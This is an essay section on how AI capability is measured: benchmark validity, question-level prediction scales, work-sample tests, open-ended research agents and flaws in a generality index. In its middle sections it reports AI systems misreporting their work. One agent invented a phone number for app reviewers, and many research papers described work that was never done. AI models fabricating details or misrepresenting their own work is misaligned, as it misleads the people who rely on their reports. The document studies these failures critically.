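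The choice of questions can also limit what a score predicts. In 12.3% of the articles, the benchmark's makers used only material that was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they used some material of this kind. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Contestants aren't allowed calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't show how well it would handle the large, awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

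Some of these judgements were uncertain. A second reviewer read 46 of the articles, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but disagreement alone cannot explain the low percentages for realistic comparisons and statistical tests.

### Predicting individual answers

Even a well-made benchmark's score is normally an average, so it doesn't show which tasks a model will fail. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME questions, but someone predicting its results from this figure alone would have to give the easiest and hardest questions the same chance of success.

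Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, predict success on individual questions by rating what each question demands. They first published the method in 2025. One of them, Hernández-Orallo, had earlier argued for testing abilities rather than skills. They wrote descriptions of 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and keeping track of what other people believe. Each demand has levels from 0 to 5 or more. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks with these descriptions, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people.

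Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions that are no harder in other respects, so abilities and demands are measured on the same scale. A model's score depends only on its own answers, unlike in factor analysis, where it also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

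For example, a small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning.

| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | What the questions demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Typically levels 2, 1 and 0 in the three kinds of reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than the hard version, but similar in other ways |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
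| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around level 4 in reasoning, and sometimes level 5 |

People describe all four as reasoning benchmarks, so someone could cite the first as evidence that the model can reason and the last as evidence that it can't. The ratings explain both results, and they also show that some benchmarks have misleading names. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions mostly vary in how much information a model has to search through.

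For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to estimate the model's chance of getting a question right from the question's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They measured the programs' accuracy with AUROC. If we pick at random one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the program gave the first a higher chance.

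| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average error in the estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the program's training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 4 points |

A model's average score is an easy predictor to beat. It gives every question the same chance of success, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Zhou and colleagues also compared their program with a language model they had trained to predict success from the wording of the questions. The language model did as well as the program on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.84, and slightly worse on new tasks, with 0.79. On new benchmarks, its accuracy fell much further than that of the ratings. It also took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for the simple program.

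Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks, which is the group testing that Hawkins recommends, and their scales still predicted performance reasonably well. The scales are based on a theory of which demands matter, drawn from psychology, studies of animal minds and AI. Intuition shaped both that theory and the descriptions of the levels. But the scales are more trustworthy than Hofstadter's guess about chess because Zhou and colleagues used them to make predictions that could fail, and most succeeded. Theory-based measurement can therefore predict performance on new tasks, provided that researchers test it on tasks they didn't use to build it.

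The predictions were less reliable for the reasoning models, which included the three most accurate models in the study and are where an employer would most need the predictions. Moving to new benchmarks reduced the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The best of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the collection had very few questions hard enough to challenge even o1.

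The tasks were also all text benchmark questions that involved no files or software. To test whether the scales predict performance on paid work, researchers could use them to rate projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, forecast which projects a model would complete, and compare the forecasts with what clients would accept. They would first have to add scales for work with images, sound and 3D models, which the current set lacks.

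## What the cases share, and the argument for judging by competence

Most of the tests below use tasks that people thought would require some form of intelligence. The exception is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs and is included for comparison.

| Test | Ability people thought it required | What passed or came close | Charge it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess against the world champion | General intelligence | Deep Blue, 1997 | False pass |
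| Turing test | Thinking, shown in open conversation | GPT-4.5 with a persona, 2025 | False failure: GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA |
| Winograd schemas | Common sense | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, 2019 | False pass |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Inferring new rules without practice | o3 in 2024, and later a tiny network that can't read | False pass by the tiny network |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | GPT-6 Astra with its provider's settings, 2026 | False failure by GPT-5.6 Sol |
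| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Best models at about 80% | False passes and false failures |

The charge of weak predictive validity is missing because hardly anybody measured both test scores and useful work for the same systems.

The case for judging by competence can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Tests built on intuition have repeatedly misjudged systems.
2. What matters is whether a system can do the work.
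3. Samples of the work are better evidence of that than proxies such as puzzles.

Therefore, people should judge general capability by competence. Premises 2 and 3 would support this conclusion even if the older tests had worked well. Premise 1 gives a reason to distrust the alternative, but it doesn't by itself favour competence, because tests of real work might be just as bad.

### The record of intuition

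Chess and the Winograd schemas fit the first premise well, and Chollet explains false passes like Deep Blue's. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, using abilities that would also help them learn other things. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of general ability in a person. But engineers and grandmasters did most of the learning for Deep Blue and built the results into the machine. Chollet thinks people who complain about the AI effect confuse the researchers' intelligence with the program it produced.

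The explanation applies to paid work too, since a machine may do a job well without abilities it can use elsewhere. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2018 neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, a useful medical task. But the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions. The task produced a false pass even though nobody had chosen it for seeming to require intelligence.

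The recent cases fit the premise less well, because GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-6 Astra were all broadly capable. A defender of the old tests could say the intuitions were right about them. But by 2025 nearly all leading systems were general language models, so even a test that passed some of them at random would have passed mostly general systems. A test that detects breadth should also fail narrow systems. ELIZA did fail the Turing test, which counts in the test's favour, but the tiny network scored about the same as o3 on ARC-AGI-1.

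Tests that measured systems poorly could still help researchers. Chollet calls benchmarks a major driver of progress in AI because they are cheap to repeat and give every team the same target. His examples include the ImageNet contest in image recognition and the DARPA Grand Challenge for self-driving vehicles. He also notes that the winning models on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, are often too specialised for the real version of the problem. A test can therefore be a good target for research and still be a poor measure of what the research has achieved. This argument is a good defence of the people who made the tests, but it doesn't justify the conclusions others drew from the scores.

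Tests based on work have also become outdated. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists five popular tests that had successors within two years: SWE-bench, ARC-AGI, τ-bench, Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizon. Only ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles. Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers can optimise a system for any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark, and this applies to software repairs as much as to coloured grids. So the first premise is right about several famous tests, but many of their faults don't come from relying on intuition.

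### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet considers performance on a task a perfectly good measure of a system if doing that task, as specified, is all that anyone wants from it. That might be true of a bank's loan model. It isn't true of a general AI, because people will give it tasks that nobody has tried and will want some idea beforehand of how well it will do.

Chollet objects to measuring skill because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge and training data, so the score doesn't show how well the system would cope with something new. Suppose two systems each reconcile 95 out of 100 sets of German accounts. One developer trained its system on 200,000 sets of German accounts, while the other gave its system the rules and 20 examples. The two are equally good for a firm in Munich. If the firm opens an office in Poland, the second system is probably the better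 choice, but the firm couldn't tell that from the scores.

Block's lookup table is the extreme case. An employer could rely on it only as long as every job was already in the table.

Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know what they are. Chollet made this point in 2019 about tests that combined many language tasks or video games. Developers could prepare for every task in the set, so the tests still measured skills, only more of them. He wants to measure how a system handles situations that are new to both the system and its developers. A program with handwritten rules may correctly classify a picture it has never processed, but perhaps only because its programmer planned for similar pictures.

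One reply is to use a wide range of tasks and keep changing it, so that training a system specially for each kind takes a lot of work. If a test draws 100 tasks at random from 10,000 kinds of digital work, a developer who has trained a system specially for 500 of those kinds can expect about five of them to come up. To score about 80% through special training alone, the developer would have to cover 8,000 kinds. If a tenth of the kinds changed every year, the developer would also have to cover about 800 new ones a year to keep up. At some point, it takes less work to build a system that can learn new tasks than to train one for each kind.

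The reply is good, but AI companies have a lot of money, and new tasks may be less new than they look. In 2024 Chollet told Communications of the ACM that ARC was "a game that you cannot practice for". Developers then found ways to practise for it, partly by altering existing puzzles to make new ones. They could do the same with office work if every new task had a familiar form.

Employers may also find a system that has had enormous amounts of training in law, accounting and programming far more useful than one that learns quickly but knows nothing yet. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which discusses Chollet's definition in a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

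Competence-based evaluation can also measure learning. Nilsson and Ng both proposed tests that involve teaching a system a job, so an evaluator could record how much instruction the system needs before its work is acceptable. This would answer much of Chollet's objection without using puzzles, as long as the developers didn't know the job in advance. Chollet counts passing Wozniak's coffee test as a sign of broad generalisation, so he and Hawkins disagree less about real work than their preferred tests suggest.

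Even a wide range of tasks may leave gaps, because an AI system that succeeds at one task may fail at a very similar one. The Yale Review gives the example of a school arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant fact that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, and found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

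Those models are now old, and Zhou and colleagues had some success at predicting results on whole benchmarks that their program had never seen, so performance on new tasks is not entirely unpredictable. But the example shows that a system can fail an untested task that closely resembles one it passed. The second premise is right about jobs that an employer can specify and test in advance. For other jobs, people need evidence of how a system handles unfamiliar work, and a record of finished tasks provides this only if some of the tasks were new to the system's developers.

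### What a work sample leaves out

Among people, work samples have predicted job performance only slightly better than general ability tests, even though a sample of the work seems like obviously better evidence than a puzzle. A further problem with AI is that evaluators tend to choose tasks they can specify exactly and grade easily.

According to Kapoor and colleagues, benchmarks can make systems look better or worse than they are. Real assignments are vaguer than benchmark tasks, and developers increasingly train models on exercises that resemble benchmarks. A model can also raise its score on multiple-choice medical questions by always guessing when unsure, which is undesirable in a system that advises doctors. But an agent that could do a job may fail the test because it reaches a usage limit or can't get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors.

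Grading costs can change what a test measures even when the tasks stay the same. Experts grade the work in GDPval, but Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA instead, a version graded by a language model. Using a model is much cheaper, though an AI judge proved far too lenient on the Remote Labor Index.

Tasks taken from real records can also mislead. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

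Kapoor and colleagues suggest supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long real-world tasks and researchers study in detail what it did. In their first trial, an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant writing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and going through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The trial cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went to repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

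A benchmark that tested only the app's code would have missed the forgotten login and the invented phone number. But one success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials can't properly rank models. Anthropic's similar experiment, where agents built a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), cost about $20,000, so few people could afford to repeat it a hundred times. Evaluators therefore have to choose between many tasks that resemble part of a job and a few that resemble most of it. The third premise is most convincing for tasks that resemble most of a job, but these are also the hardest to score.

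### Work that is hard to check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. A improvement in a program's speed is easy to verify, because anyone can time the program. Research is more open-ended, because researchers have to decide which ideas to try, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up on an approach.

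Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

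The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed ideas much like the human authors' but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, had nearly all the same problems.

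This is a very small study. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review would avoid that bias but has other faults. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, ten such papers have about a 65% chance of producing at least one acceptance:

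1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Newer models have also struggled with open-ended research. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements set by the people who wrote the problems. About 114 failed a research integrity check, most often because the systems described work they hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing that check, but it also judged the papers. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

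Astra's results suggest that its performance depends more on how easily a task can be checked than on whether the task is invented or real. With its provider's settings, it had an almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's invented games and did nearly as well on TheoPhysEval's research calculations, both of which have definite answers that a computer can score. But none of its papers on the 15 open problems met every requirement. The comparison isn't exact, because meeting every requirement of a research project is a stricter standard than getting a calculation right.

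The divide may exist because reinforcement learning needs results that can be checked quickly. Developers can use it to train a model on huge numbers of puzzles or software repairs, but not easily on decisions such as whether to abandon a research project. An evaluator who replaces puzzles with checkable office tasks may therefore still be testing the kind of task that models learn most easily.

But the divide isn't clean. At OpenAI, agents did far worse at writing code for serving models than at communication tasks, although code is easier to check automatically. GDPval and the Turing test need human judges, and models have done well on both. So needing a human grader doesn't seem to make work hard for AI. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had more trouble judging whether their own work was good enough and deciding what to do when it wasn't.

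It is also hard to show that the gap is growing, because nobody has given a long series of models the same open-ended tasks. There are signs of progress on such tasks in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), which reports where OpenAI's researchers said their ideas came from. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. But other researchers complained that agents still lacked research taste.

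Theories of intelligence may help evaluators find what checkable tasks leave out. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI benchmarks concentrate on abilities that systems have already mastered and leave others largely unmeasured, including cognitive flexibility and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). The research agents that kept following a bad plan seem to have lacked something like these two abilities. An evaluator could use such a theory to choose real assignments in which the original plan is bound to fail, and see whether the system notices.

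### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues want to replace intelligence with generality, which they define as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

generality = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the system's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. If evaluators draw tasks at random according to Q, the system's average score estimates its generality. Dhar and colleagues argue that this method doesn't require evaluators to believe in a single underlying ability called intelligence, or in a fixed list of tasks that demonstrate it.

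This is close to what an employer wants to know, but somebody has to choose Q. Suppose one system succeeds at 90% of bookkeeping tasks and 30% of animation tasks, and another succeeds at 50% and 80%.

| Share of tasks in Q | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 80% bookkeeping, 20% animation | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 20% bookkeeping, 80% animation | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Each system is more general than the other under one of the distributions. Dhar and colleagues say the sample should be diverse and representative, but a sample could represent several things. An evaluator could weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, by wages or by expected AI revenue, and each choice reflects a view about what matters. Choosing weights therefore requires judgement, as choosing puzzles does, but the judgement is easier to examine because an evaluator can publish the weights and other people can recalculate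 the result with their own.

Testing more tasks doesn't remove the need to choose a task distribution. Dhar and colleagues show that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the estimate's error by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks give an estimate about ten times as precise as one task. But the estimate still applies only to the chosen distribution, Q. If Q contains no animation, a larger sample will only measure the other work more precisely.

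### An index that falls as ability rises

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences. Two systems could have the same average although one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore add an index based on how a system's successes are spread across levels of difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

index = 1 / S

In this formula, h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the system's success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success rate. The index penalises systems for being more capable, although Dhar and colleagues call it a direct measure of generality.

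Take a system that completes every task up to difficulty a and nothing harder:

1. Its success rate is 1 between 0 and a, so the average difficulty h̄ is a/2.
2. Integrating (h − a/2)² from 0 to a gives S² = a³/12.
3. If a is 2, S² is 8/12, or about 0.67. S is then about 0.82 and the index is about 1.22.
4. If a is 4, S² is 64/12, or about 5.33. S is then about 2.31 and the index is about 0.43.

The second system can do everything the first can, and harder tasks too, but its index is only about a third as high.

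The index comes from Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, but they calculated the spread differently:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Ψ is the area under the success curve, which they call capability, and M is the integral of h·ψ(h). For a system that completes everything up to difficulty a, Ψ is a and M is a²/2, so the spread is zero whatever a is. Its generality is therefore infinite, the highest possible value, and its capability is a separate number. The two versions give very different results for four simple systems:

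| What the system completes | Dhar and colleagues' index | 2021 generality | 2021 capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 1.22 | infinite | 2 |
| Everything up to difficulty 4 | 0.43 | infinite | 4 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty up to 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Only tasks of difficulty 3 to 4 | 3.46 | 0.41 | 1 |

The newer index gives its highest value to the system that can't do any easy tasks, and it ranks a system that fails half the time above one that always succeeds over the same range. These faults come from the changed formula and don't affect Dhar and colleagues' definition of generality as expected performance.

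The 2021 measure can help detect false passes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had completed letter series like those in intelligence tests. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern but failed at simpler series that didn't, which a total score would have hidden.

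However, the measure depends on how evaluators define difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also compared 419 computer programs for identifying species of iris. The most general program was a type of decision tree under one definition of difficulty and a support vector machine, a different method of classification, under another.

METR's time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which is the obvious choice for office work. But on the Remote Labor Index, longer projects weren't harder for models. If an evaluator measured difficulty by human time there, a model that was good at documents and bad at animation would seem to fail at random, but sorting its failures by type of work would show the pattern.
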